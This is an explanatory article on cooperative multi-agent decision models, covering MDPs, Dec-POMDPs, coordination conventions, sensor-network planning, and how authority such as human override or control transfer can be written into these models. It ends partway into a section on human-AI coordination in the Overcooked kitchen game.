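# Cooperative decision processes in which agents, including humans, differ in authority

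## Teams, joint policies and authority

A cooperative multi-agent decision process is a mathematical model of several agents that act step by step toward a shared goal. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a robot, a sensor, a program or a person. The model specifies the situations the team may face, the actions open to each member, the probability of each outcome and a score for the team. A planning algorithm then computes what each member should do. Engineers have built such models for robots that carry loads together, sensor networks and computers that share a communication channel.

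In the classic models, all team members have equal authority. This is reasonable for two identical robots, but it poorly describes a car whose driver can grab the wheel or a machine whose owner can switch it off. Researchers have also developed a range of models in which one agent's choice overrides another's, and these build on the same few definitions as the classic ones.

### One robot in front of two doors

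A Markov decision process (MDP) models a single agent. It has five parts, ⟨S, A, P, R, T⟩:

- S is the set of states, the situations that the agent can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- P holds the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
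- T is the horizon, the number of steps the agent gets.

"Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some versions run forever and replace the horizon with a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A robot is in a corridor with two doors and has two tries to get through one of them. The right door always opens and gives a reward of 6. The left door opens half the time and gives a reward of 10 when it does. There are two states, "in the corridor" and "through", and P(through | corridor, left) is 0.5. A policy says what the robot does in each state at each step, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. We can find it by working backward from the last try. On that try, the right door is worth 6 and the left door only 5 on average, so the robot should go right.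 On the first try, going left gives 10 half the time and otherwise leaves the robot with a last try worth 6. That averages 8, which is more than the 6 from going right, so the best policy is to try left first and then right.

Often the agent can't see the state. Suppose that one of the doors is locked, that each is equally likely to be the locked one, and that the robot earns 10 for choosing the open door on its only try. It has a sensor that points to the open door 80% of the time. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) handles this by adding two parts to the tuple: Ω, the set of observations, and O(o | a, s′), the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. The robot's policy now maps its observation history to an action. The robot can summarize that history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Before any reading, its belief that the left door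 is open is 0.5, and a guess earns 5 on average. After one reading that points left, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.8, and the expected reward rises to 8. If each reading reduces the reward by 1, the first is well worth taking. A single further reading is not, because it would either agree with the first or return the belief to 0.5, and the expected reward before deductions would still average 8.

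### Two robots, one reward

Now two robots stand in the corridor. Both doors are open and equally good. The robots choose at the same moment, and they receive a shared reward of 10 if they pick the same door and 0 if they don't.

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes left | 10 | 0 |
| Robot 1 goes right | 0 | 10 |

Each cell of the table is a joint action, one action for each agent. The number in it is a common reward, a single score that all agents try to maximize. A joint policy is one policy for each agent. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, combined these in the multi-agent MDP (MMDP), a model in which every agent sees the full state. Its tuple is ⟨D, S, A, P, R, T⟩. D is the list of agents. A is the set of joint actions, all the combinations of one action from each agent's own set (A₁ for robot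 1 and A₂ for robot 2). The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) and the reward R(s, a₁, a₂) depend on all the agents' actions. The other elements are the same as in the MDP.

Because every agent sees the full state, an MMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP in which a single imaginary controller picks joint actions. In the two-door problem, the controller would see that left-left and right-right both give a reward of 10, and pick either one. The robots have no such controller. Each can calculate the same two optimal joint actions, but must then choose its own half of one of them separately. If robot 1 goes left with probability p and robot 2 goes left with probability q, the team's average reward is 10 × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]. When q is one half, the average is 5 for any p, so robot 1 can't improve it alone. If the robots always choose different doors from each other, the team gets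 0 every time.

This is Boutilier's coordination problem, which arises in a state where at least two agents each have more than one action that belongs to some optimal joint action, and some combinations of those actions are bad. The robots have the same goal, so conflicting goals don't cause the problem.

Boutilier discusses several solutions, including conventions that a designer imposes and conventions that agents learn. One method is to rank the agents. All robots share the same order of agents and the same order of actions. The first robot takes the earliest action on its list that appears in any optimal joint action. The second takes the earliest action that appears in an optimal joint action with the first robot's choice, and so on down the ranking. The robots don't need to communicate, because each can run the whole procedure itself. Robot 1 goes left, robot 2 works out that robot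 1 goes left, and the team earns 10.

A second way to earn 10 is for robot 1 to walk to a door while robot 2 watches and follows. This method needs no shared list of doors, but robot 2 must be able to see robot 1, and someone must decide who goes first.

The value of a situation depends on which of these devices the team has. Suppose the robots can skip the doors and take a safe passage worth 7. With a convention in place, the doors are worth 10 and the robots should go there, but with coin flips the doors are worth only 5 and the robots should take the passage. Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, handles this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. For the doors, the extra entry could record whether the robots have matched yet, assuming that once they match by luck they stay with that door. With two rounds to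 play, trying the doors once and retreating to the passage if that fails yields 13.5 on average, while the passage alone yields 14. With three rounds, trying the doors first yields 22 on average and the passage alone yields 21. Trying to match by luck is therefore worthwhile if enough rounds remain to benefit from a match.

Chance can also determine the ranking. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011), which is about agents that share a reward but don't yet know the game, includes a procedure for agents that start without a common order. Each picks an action at random, and whoever picked the lower-numbered one becomes the first agent. If they pick the same number, they draw again. Because they share a reward, swapping the order would make neither worse off.

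### When each robot sees only its own part

The MMDP gives all agents the same information, which robots in different rooms may not have. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), a conference paper from 2000 that went online in 2013, defined the decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), which drops this assumption. Its tuple is ⟨D, S, A, P, R, Ω, O, T⟩. Ω now contains a separate set of observations for each agent, Ω₁ for robot 1 and Ω₂ for robot 2. O(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that robot 1 receives o₁ and robot 2 receives o₂ after their joint action has led to state s′. Each agent has a local policy, which maps the history of its own observations to an action, and a joint policy again consists of one local policy per agent. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, but finding the best joint policy for two or more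 agents is in general far harder.

The door example shows how a team can do worse when its members can't share what they observe. One door is again locked, and the team earns 10 only if both robots choose the open one. Each robot has its own 80% sensor, the errors are independent, and the robots can't talk. On average, they earn 5 if both ignore their sensors and go left. If each follows its own sensor, both are right 64% of the time and they earn 6.4, the most they can earn without communicating. If robot 2 could watch robot 1 and copy it, ignoring its own sensor, they would earn 8.

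Conventions also get harder, as a recent experiment with language models shows. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that have made no prior agreement can play simple Dec-POMDPs together. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb, which doesn't affect the score, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the score by 5. Using the bulb earns 10 if they have agreed on a code, but without one Bob's guess is a coin flip worth 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall for a certain 5.

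Pairs of different frontier models scored well below 5. In one failed episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, called it natural that "light on" means dog. Programs that the models wrote to play the game often fell back on alphabetical order. This is close to Boutilier's ranked list of actions, but a ranking only works if every agent has the same one, and the models didn't. Some put "on" before "off", which isn't alphabetical, and so paired the lit bulb with the cat. Others read off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the dark bulb with the cat. In German the order of the animals is reversed, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Results for newer models are mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When the agents were given a short shared text telling them to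 avoid arbitrary conventions, they reliably took the 5, which is half of what a shared convention would have earned.

### Two assumptions in the tuple

Models of this kind usually assume that the agents have comparable goals and comparable authority. The first assumption appears in the tuple as a single reward function, R, shared by all the agents. If robots 1 and 2 had separate reward functions, R₁ and R₂, the model would be a stochastic game. A joint policy that is best for robot 1 could then be bad for robot 2, so "the best joint policy" would no longer have a clear meaning.

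The assumption about authority is implicit in how P and R use the joint action. They take all the agents' choices at once and use each one unchanged. If robot 1 chooses left and robot 2 chooses right, then robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right. No rule lets robot 1's choice override robot 2's. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, make this point about earlier multi-agent MDPs generally, including those in which each agent depends on only a few others.

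The MMDP tuple doesn't require agents to have equal authority. For example, we can give robot 1 a third action, "left for both", and define the transition probabilities P so that this action sends both robots through the left door whatever robot 2 chose. The result is still an MMDP, and a central controller can solve it in the usual way, but robot 1 now has a power over robot 2 that robot 2 doesn't have over it. Equal authority is therefore a modeling convention. A modeler who wants a human with a veto can often write the veto into the transition probabilities or add a variable to the state, though this doesn't guarantee a good model of a human.

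### Five kinds of authority

Authority is one agent's right, fixed by the rules of the model, to have its choice prevail over another's on a particular matter. An agent can have the final say on one matter and no say on another. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the everyday example of a user who lets a software agent gather information but expects to make the consequential decisions. The user often specifies the desired result much more clearly than this division of decisions. Five matters come up repeatedly in the models.

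One agent may have authority over the team's goal. Suppose a human wants to get to the room behind one of the doors, and the team earns 10 only if everyone goes there. The reward then depends on the human's choice of room, and the robot has to serve that choice. Having this authority is different from knowing something the robot doesn't, though the two are easy to confuse. A robot with a good sensor could know better than the human which door is locked, but the human decides which room to reach, so a robot with a different opinion about that is wrong.

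Authority can also concern who is in control, meaning whose actions drive the system. The state gets an extra variable that names the agent in charge, and P uses that agent's action and ignores the other's. The rules for transferring control can differ between agents. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a human can take over from the autonomous system without its agreement, but handing control back requires both to agree. The system keeps control as long as the advantage of human control stays below a threshold that is inversely proportional to the human's propensity to override. If one operator is four times as ready to step in as another, the threshold is a quarter as high. A tired or trusting operator has the same formal rights but leaves the system in control for longer.

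An agent may also have authority to override another agent's action by stopping or correcting it. For example, if robot 1 heads for the left door, a human might halt it or send it to the right door. An override does not necessarily transfer control, because robot 1 may still choose its next move after the human cancels one.

Authority can also come from the order of commitment. The leader commits to a policy first, and the follower sees it and plays a best response, the policy that does best against the leader's. Robot 2 is free to go through the other door, but doing so earns 0, so robot 1's choice prevails. Boutilier's ranking is similar but weaker. It only picks among joint actions that are equally good for everyone, so the first robot on the list, unlike a leader, can never hold the team to a worse one.

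The last is who does which task. Suppose the team earns a reward of 10 if one robot pushes a heavy door open while the other carries a load through, and nothing otherwise. Robot 1 gets the door open nine times in ten and robot 2 five times in ten. Whoever assigns the tasks chooses between an average reward of 9 with robot 1 at the door and 5 with robot 2 there.

Other papers classify authority differently. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes authority over carrying out a task, breaking it into parts, starting it and rearranging the collaboration. That suits software teams, where somebody outside the model has usually set the goal already. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) lists individual acts that the rules may permit, such as proposing, executing, approving, stopping or reassigning. A right only to propose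 can matter a great deal, but it doesn't meet the definition used for the five kinds, because a proposal doesn't prevail over anything.

### Authority without skill, and information without authority

The agent in charge need not be the one that knows most or performs best, because the models represent authority separately from skill and information. Skill is part of P, as the chance that an agent's action has the effect it wants. Information is represented by Ω and O, and authority by the rules about whose choice counts. In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Beller, Flemisch and colleagues likewise treat ability, authority, control and responsibility as four separate concepts for the design of human–machine systems.

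An agent can have authority, ability or information without having the other two. The robot that assigns the tasks at the heavy door may be the weak one, and a strong robot may have to push where it is told. In one of their proofs, Bernstein and colleagues add a third agent that observes the complete state but has only one action, so it can't affect anything.

In a version of the locked-door example, robot 1 has a sensor that is right 90% of the time and robot 2 has one that is right 60% of the time. If robot 1 leads and robot 2 follows, the team earns 9 on average. If robot 2 leads using only its own sensor, the team earns 6 on average, and robot 1 can't improve the result by choosing differently from robot 2, because that earns 0. If robot 1 reports its reading before robot 2 chooses, the team earns 9 again with robot 2 still leading. A team with a badly informed leader can therefore either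 replace the leader or keep the leader in authority and give it better information.

Organizational theorists recognized long before roboticists that the unit that gathers information need not be the unit that decides. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces this recognition to the 1940s. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they argue that the structure of information determines who has real authority. The definition of authority as a right in the rules corresponds to their formal authority.

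An agent can have formal authority over a decision but little influence on it. Suppose a human must approve every door that robot 1 proposes, but has no reading of their own. The human does best by approving every time, which earns 9, while insisting on the other door earns 1, so the robot effectively decides. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that such checkpoints can become ceremonial, and that people may then have to answer for outcomes they had no real means of controlling. It holds that approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. In terms of the tuple, a right to override is of little use to a human whose Ω contains only the machine's proposal.

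## A sensor network in which all agents are equal

In a row of sensors that track moving targets, each sensor chooses where to point, no sensor can turn another, and all share one reward. *Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Nair, Varakantham and colleagues, 2005) made this the standard example of a Dec-POMDP in which each agent has only a few neighbors. A sensor can scan in one of four compass directions or switch off. To track a target, two sensors with overlapping areas must scan the same spot at the same time. The targets come and go at random, and the sensors' actions don't affect them.

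The smallest version has three sensors in a row, each of which can scan west, scan east or turn off. Say that target 1 can appear between sensors 1 and 2, and target 2 between sensors 2 and 3. The team gets a reward of 90 for tracking target 1 and 70 for tracking target 2, and loses 5 for each sensor that scans without success. If target 1 is present, it will be there at the next step with probability 0.8, and if it is absent, it will appear with probability 0.5. For target 2, these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.4.

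Sensor 2 can help only one neighbor at a time. Suppose target 1 was absent a moment ago and target 2 was present. Scanning for target 1 would earn 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 40 on average, and scanning for target 2 would earn 0.75 × 70 − 0.25 × 10 = 50. Sensor 2 should therefore turn east, but this helps only if sensor 3 turns west at the same time. Sensor 3 acts on its own readings, which miss a target 20% of the time and report one that isn't there 10% of the time. If sensor 3 stays off while sensor 1 keeps scanning, the team loses 10.

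### Why joint planning explodes

A sensor's policy gives an action for every possible history of its readings. Each reading is either "target present" or "target absent", so there is one (empty) history before the first action, two before the second, four before the third and eight before the fourth, or 15 in all. With three actions to choose from for each history, one sensor has 3^15 deterministic policies over four steps, about 14 million. Any policy of one sensor can go with any policy of another, so a pair has 3^30 joint policies, about 2 × 10^14. A computer that evaluated a million of them every second would need six and a half years to evaluate them all. Adding a step increases the number of policies more than adding a sensor does. Over five steps there are 31 histories, so a single sensor has 3^31 policies, three times as many as the pair has over four.

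A good algorithm doesn't have to try every policy, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can make the general problem easy. They framed planning as the yes-or-no question of whether any joint policy has an expected total reward of at least K over a horizon shorter than the number of states. For two or more agents, this question is NEXP-complete. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. "Complete" means that the question is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

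The proof uses a tiling problem that was already known to be NEXP-complete. The problem is to decide whether one can tile an n × n floor, starting with a particular tile in the corner, given some types of tile and rules about which types may lie next to each other. With n written in binary, thirty digits are enough to specify a floor a billion tiles wide, so the solution can be much larger than the description of the problem.

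Bernstein and colleagues turn the floor into a game for two agents. Each agent sees one of two randomly chosen positions and names a tile. The team loses a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, if the positions are adjacent and the tiles are incompatible, or if the first position is the corner and the first agent names the wrong tile. Because neither agent knows the other's position, the team can avoid ever losing a point only if both policies contain the same correct tiling of the whole floor. A joint policy that averages zero therefore exists exactly when a tiling does. The model stays small because its state records only how the two positions relate, not the positions themselves.

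Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs have none either. Exact planning most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, as it does in the policy count. By comparison, MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, and exact algorithms for finite-horizon POMDPs take only exponential time.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in difficulty from POMDPs to Dec-POMDPs to the lack of a common belief state. Sensors 2 and 3 have different beliefs, and the right action for sensor 2 depends on what sensor 3 has probably seen. A channel that made every observation public would give the team a common belief and make the problem centralized again. More limited communication may not help as much. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein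 (2011) found that communication left the worst case as hard as before in every class of problems they considered.

### Ten sensors in a chain

The tiling game is hard because any position may have to fit with any other, but real sensors mostly have to fit with the ones next to them. Nair and colleagues express this by writing the team's reward as a sum, R(s, a) = Σ R_l(s_l, a_l), where each term l depends on the states and actions of one small group of agents and on the positions of the targets. In the sensor network, each group is either a pair of sensors with overlapping areas or a single sensor, whose term lowers the reward when it scans. Two agents are neighbors if they appear in the same term.

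In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr represent this structure as a coordination graph, with a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that must coordinate directly. They find the best joint action by variable elimination, which eliminates one agent at a time.

Ten sensors stand in a row, and each faces north, south, east or west for a single step. Two neighbors score only if the left one faces east and the right one faces west. From left to right, the nine gaps between the sensors are worth 6, 9, 6, 2, 7, 8, 3, 4 and 5. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint actions, but the reward can be stored in nine tables, one for each pair of neighbors, with 4 × 4 = 16 entries each.

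The calculation starts with sensor 10, which appears only in a table with sensor 9. If sensor 9 faces east, sensor 10 should face west, and their gap earns 5. If sensor 9 faces any other way, the gap earns nothing. Sensor 10 sends these two values to sensor 9 and drops out. Sensor 9 then works out its best reply to sensor 8. If sensor 8 faces east, sensor 9 can earn 4 by facing west or 5 with sensor 10 by facing east, so it should face east. East is also best if sensor 8 faces any other way, so sensor 9 is worth 5 in both cases. Sensor 8 is next. If sensor 7 faces east, sensor 8 should face west, which earns 3 on top of the 5 from the end of the row. The other sensors follow in the same way.

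| Sensor eliminated | Best total so far if its left neighbor faces east | Best total so far otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 13 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |
| 2 | 27 | 24 |

Only sensor 1 is left. It faces east, because the team then earns 27, compared with 24 for any other choice. Each sensor's choice then determines the next one's: sensor 2 faces west, sensor 3 faces east, and so on until all ten are paired. The team earns 6 + 6 + 7 + 3 + 5 = 27 and leaves the most valuable gap unwatched. Choosing that gap first, and then the most valuable of those still available, would have earned 9 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 24. Elimination uses the 144 entries in the nine tables, whereas an exhaustive search would check more than a million joint actions.

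Sensor 1 chooses first here and the others follow, but this order is only a detail of the calculation and doesn't make sensor 1 a leader. If the elimination starts from the other end, sensor 10 chooses first and all ten sensors end up facing the same way as before.

How much computation elimination saves depends on the shape of the graph. Guestrin and colleagues use an example with four agents in a ring. Eliminating agent 4 produces a table over agents 2 and 3, which adds an edge between them. In general, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the graph's induced width, which is the largest number of remaining agents that any agent is connected to when it is eliminated, under the best elimination order. The width is 1 for the chain. If all ten sensors overlapped with one another, it would be 9, and the first elimination would have to go through all 4^10 combinations.

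Over many steps, the long-run value of a state need not split into small terms even if the reward does. Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate this value by a weighted sum of small functions and compute the weights by linear programming, with no general guarantee of how good the approximation is. *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (Guestrin and Gordon, 2013) also distributes that computation among the agents. Each local planner receives rewards or penalties for actions that help or hurt its neighbors, and the planners revise their plans until the plans stop changing.

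### What transition independence buys

In the sensor network the long-run value does split exactly, thanks to two more assumptions. Transition independence means that each agent's own part of the state responds only to that agent's action and to things no agent controls:

P(s′ | s, a) = P_u(s_u′ | s_u) × Π P_i(s_i′ | s_i, s_u, a_i)

Here s_u is the part of the state that no agent can affect, such as the targets' positions, and s_i is agent i's own part. Observation independence is the corresponding assumption about the sensors' readings. If a scan by sensor 1 could scare a target toward sensor 3, transition independence would fail. Sensor 3's expected reward would then depend on the policy of a sensor with which it shares no reward.

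Nair and colleagues prove from these assumptions that the expected reward of a joint policy is a sum over the same small groups as the reward. A sensor looking for a better policy can therefore ignore all agents except its neighbors. In their algorithm LID-JESP, the sensors start with random policies and exchange them with their neighbors. Each computes its best response and how much the team would gain from it. A sensor switches to its new policy if its gain is the largest in its neighborhood, so sensors that aren't neighbors can switch in the same cycle. Every switch raises the team's expected reward. The cycle repeats until no sensor can raise it further by switching alone, which can happen at a joint policy that two sensors could still improve by changing together.

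The researchers tested the algorithm on chains of three and four sensors and on a P-shaped network of five. At longer horizons, it ran about ten times as fast as algorithms that did not use the network's structure. On the four-sensor chain with a horizon of two steps, it needed 3.4 cycles on average, compared with 4.8 when every sensor counted as a neighbor of every other.

Nair and colleagues also give an algorithm that always finds the best joint policy if the network is a tree. It resembles the elimination along the chain, except that each sensor chooses among whole policies rather than directions. Over four steps, one pair of neighbors would have about 2 × 10^14 combinations to compare, while each pair in the chain had 16. So local structure keeps the number of combinations from exploding as sensors are added, but not as steps are added. In the tests, this exact algorithm was orders of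 magnitude slower than LID-JESP.

Other restrictions can reduce the difficulty further. Goldman and Zilberstein use independent transitions, independent observations and rewards for reaching a goal to identify classes of problems with complexity between NEXP and P, and they solve two useful goal-oriented classes in polynomial time. *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2008) makes planning more scalable without assuming full independence.

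Giving the agents more information can prevent the value function from splitting exactly into a sum. Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues point out that the value function of a fully observable MMDP lacks this additive structure, and they had to develop a different method for fully observable, transition-independent teams. An agent that sees the whole state can react to events at the far end of the network, so its neighbors' rewards then depend on those events too.

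### Ignoring distant agents

*Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes*, by Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, studies teams of agents that directly affect only their neighbors. Under a stability condition, the agents can ignore everything more than m links away and still perform close to the global optimum, and the gap shrinks exponentially as m grows.

*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) examines when this kind of shortcut is safe for a team that maximizes its long-run average reward. It measures influence between agents with a matrix, H = Eˢ + EᵃΠ. Eˢ records how strongly each agent's state can affect every agent's next state, Eᵃ does the same for actions, and Π records how strongly each agent's policy reacts to each state. If the largest eigenvalue of H (in absolute value) is below 1, influence fades exponentially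 with distance. In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 influences agent 2 but not the reverse, and every nonzero entry of H is 0.6. An older test based on row sums gives no guarantee here, because one row sums to 1.2. But the largest eigenvalue is 0.6, and looking ten links away brings the error below 0.01.

The same structure helps agents that have to learn because no accurate model is available. Zhang and Lesser, in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, distribute the learning over a network like that of the sensors. When agents learn from a single total reward, each has trouble working out how much of the reward its own actions caused. The method in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) follows the paths along which agents interact and drops the local rewards that are irrelevant to a given agent. In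 another common scheme, agents choose in order, and each takes account of all earlier choices. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, replace this scheme with a graph, so that an agent need not depend on every predecessor.

### Equality as symmetry

None of these methods needs the agents to be interchangeable. van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks*, do use a form of interchangeability, and they define it precisely. An MMDP has a symmetry if some transformation L of the states, together with a matching transformation K of the joint actions, leaves all rewards and transition probabilities unchanged:

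R(s, a) = R(L[s], K[a]) and P(s′ | s, a) = P(L[s′] | L[s], K[a])

Four traffic lights stand at the corners of a square. If we rotate the whole scene clockwise by 90 degrees, including the cars, the upper-left light is in the situation the lower-left light was in before, except that what was to the north is now to the east. The upper-left light should therefore do what the lower-left light would have done, also rotated by 90 degrees. A model with such a symmetry always has an optimal policy with the same symmetry, in which an agent's action depends on its situation and not on its name or number.

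van der Pol and colleagues built this rule into a neural network, so that experience in one orientation counts for all four. They tested it on three or four simulated drones that had to trap a poacher, which took at least two of them. The drones couldn't see each other and could send messages only to drones close by. The network learned good joint policies from fewer steps than an ordinary message-passing network, and also from fewer than networks trained with rotated copies of the data. It had a similar advantage with four simulated traffic lights. The method covers exact symmetries only.

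By this standard the three sensors aren't quite symmetric. Flipping the row swaps sensors 1 and 3, but it also swaps a target worth 90 with one worth 70. Neither sensor can overrule the other, so a lack of symmetry doesn't imply a difference in authority. But if one agent can override another and can't be overridden by it, swapping the two changes the transition probabilities, so the swap is not a symmetry.

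Strict symmetry can also make a team perform worse. For the two robots at the equally good doors, a symmetric policy amounts to choosing doors at random. A convention such as "always go left" does better because it breaks the symmetry.

### Influence that runs one way

Dolgov and Durfee (2004), in *Graphical Models in Local, Asymmetric Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, study models in which one agent can affect another without being affected in return. They say that this asymmetry "often occurs in domains with authority-driven relationships between agents". The models are defined by the one-way dependence, and authority is a reason to expect them to be useful. For some classes of problems, this dependence makes both the description and the solution exponentially smaller.

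Part of the simplification may come from the agents' goals. Nair and colleagues note that each agent in this work maximizes its own utility, not the team's. The upstream agent can therefore ignore the downstream agent when it plans. Under a common reward, it would have to consider its effects downstream. One-way structure can also help teams, however. Qu and Li (2019), in *Exploiting Fast Decaying and Locality in Multi-Agent MDP with Tree Dependence Structure*, find nearly optimal local policies in polynomial time when the dependencies form a one-way tree.

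An agent with one-way influence over another can change what the other's choices lead to without having the right to override those choices. A driver who brakes affects the car behind but isn't in charge of it. Suppose sensor 1 draws current from sensor 2 whenever it scans, so that sensor 2 finds a target six times in ten instead of nine. Sensor 2 can look for a target worth 10 or one worth 5. The expected values of these options fall from 9 and 4.5 to 6 and 3, but sensor 2 still chooses between them. If sensor 1 could also order it to look for the less valuable target, the expected value would be 3 whatever sensor 2 chose.

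Both cases look the same in a dependence graph, with an arrow from sensor 1 to sensor 2. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action, whatever agent 2 does. Whether that amounts to authority depends on what the state represents. Agent 1 is steering if the state is the direction in which agent 2 travels, but is only passing on information if the state is a screen on which agent 2 reads agent 1's reports.

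Some models contain something like an override. In *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026), an action consists of one decision for the whole network and one for each node, and some of the network-wide decisions deactivate all the others. However, a single controller makes all these decisions, so no agent overrules another. Sleight and Durfee come closer to authority between agents in *Organizational Design Principles and Techniques for Decision-Theoretic Agents*, where an organization influences an agent by replacing parts of the agent's model, such as its set of actions. For example, the organization could remove "scan east" from a sensor's set of actions, so that the sensor can no longer choose it.

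### When one node is a person

We now add a human operator, who can either leave the row of ten sensors alone or fix one sensor in a direction of the operator's choice. The operator has 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 actions. Including the operator in each of the nine tables increases each table from 16 entries to 656, which a computer can still handle easily.

The independence assumptions hold less well, because what sensor 4 scans, and so what it observes, now depends on the operator's action as well as its own. If the operator reacts to readings from the whole row, sensors 1 and 10 also affect each other, although they share no reward.

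The matrix H gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the operator can re-aim all ten sensors with one order, the sensors have no other link, and a change in any one sensor's state shifts the probabilities of the operator's orders by at most α. Every entry of H for the ten sensors is then α, and the largest eigenvalue is 10α. The guarantee that influence fades requires α to be below 0.1, meaning that the operator barely responds to any single sensor. Even then, every sensor is one link away from every other, so no agent is distant enough to ignore.

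There is also no obvious way to obtain the operator's policy. The sensors in LID-JESP exchange complete policies and then follow them. A person can't list in advance what they would do after every possible history of readings, and might not follow such a list anyway. An algorithm can compute what the operator should do, but the sensors' policies must be based on what the operator will do. Predicting this requires a human model, a rule or trained program that stands in for the person.

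The operator may also disagree with the rewards. In the three-sensor row, target 1 is present about 71% of the time in the long run and target 2 about 62%. Without any readings, scanning for target 1 earns 61 on average and scanning for target 2 earns 39, so sensor 2 should face west. If the operator decides that target 2 is now worth 140, scanning for it earns 82 on average and sensor 2 should face east. Sensors that still use the old reward will keep facing the wrong way, however well they coordinate.

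## A shared kitchen in which the human is an equal partner

The simplest way to add a person to a team is to make them one more agent in the tuple, with their own actions, the same reward as the machine and no special rights. Researchers usually test this approach in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks make onion soup in a small kitchen. On each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the game is an MMDP, a special case of a Dec-POMDP.

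Neither cook can give the other an order. A person who wants the robot to stop can only stand in its way, and the robot can do the same to the person.

### The partner as part of the environment

The main attraction of this approach is that the Dec-POMDP stays as it is, and the only new problem is predicting the partner. Suppose a human model gives π_H(a_H | s), the probability that the person takes action a_H in state s. The robot can then average over everything the person might do:

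P_R(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) × P(s′ | s, a_R, a_H)

Averaging the rewards in the same way gives an ordinary MDP in which the robot is the only agent and the person is part of the environment, as the soup's cooking time is.

Suppose the two cooks have to walk around a central counter. They deliver a soup worth 20 if they go in the same direction, but if they go in opposite directions they collide and deliver nothing. If the person goes clockwise 70% of the time, the robot earns 14 on average by going clockwise and 6 by going the other way. So the robot should go clockwise, and the two don't need to agree on anything first.

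This also removes most of the difficulty of joint planning. Finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, but a robot with a fixed partner only has to solve an MDP, or a POMDP if the person's behavior depends on something hidden, such as which pot they are heading for. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that a best response to the human model is optimal if the model is perfect. The human model π_H includes the person's slowness, habits and stubbornness, so the designer needs no separate theory of how people differ from robots.

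### Why practice with copies fails

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, where a human's mistakes only help the machine. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, the AI picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. When the game is cooperative, the AI picks a move that earns 8 points if the human replies well, but it gets only 1 when the human doesn't.

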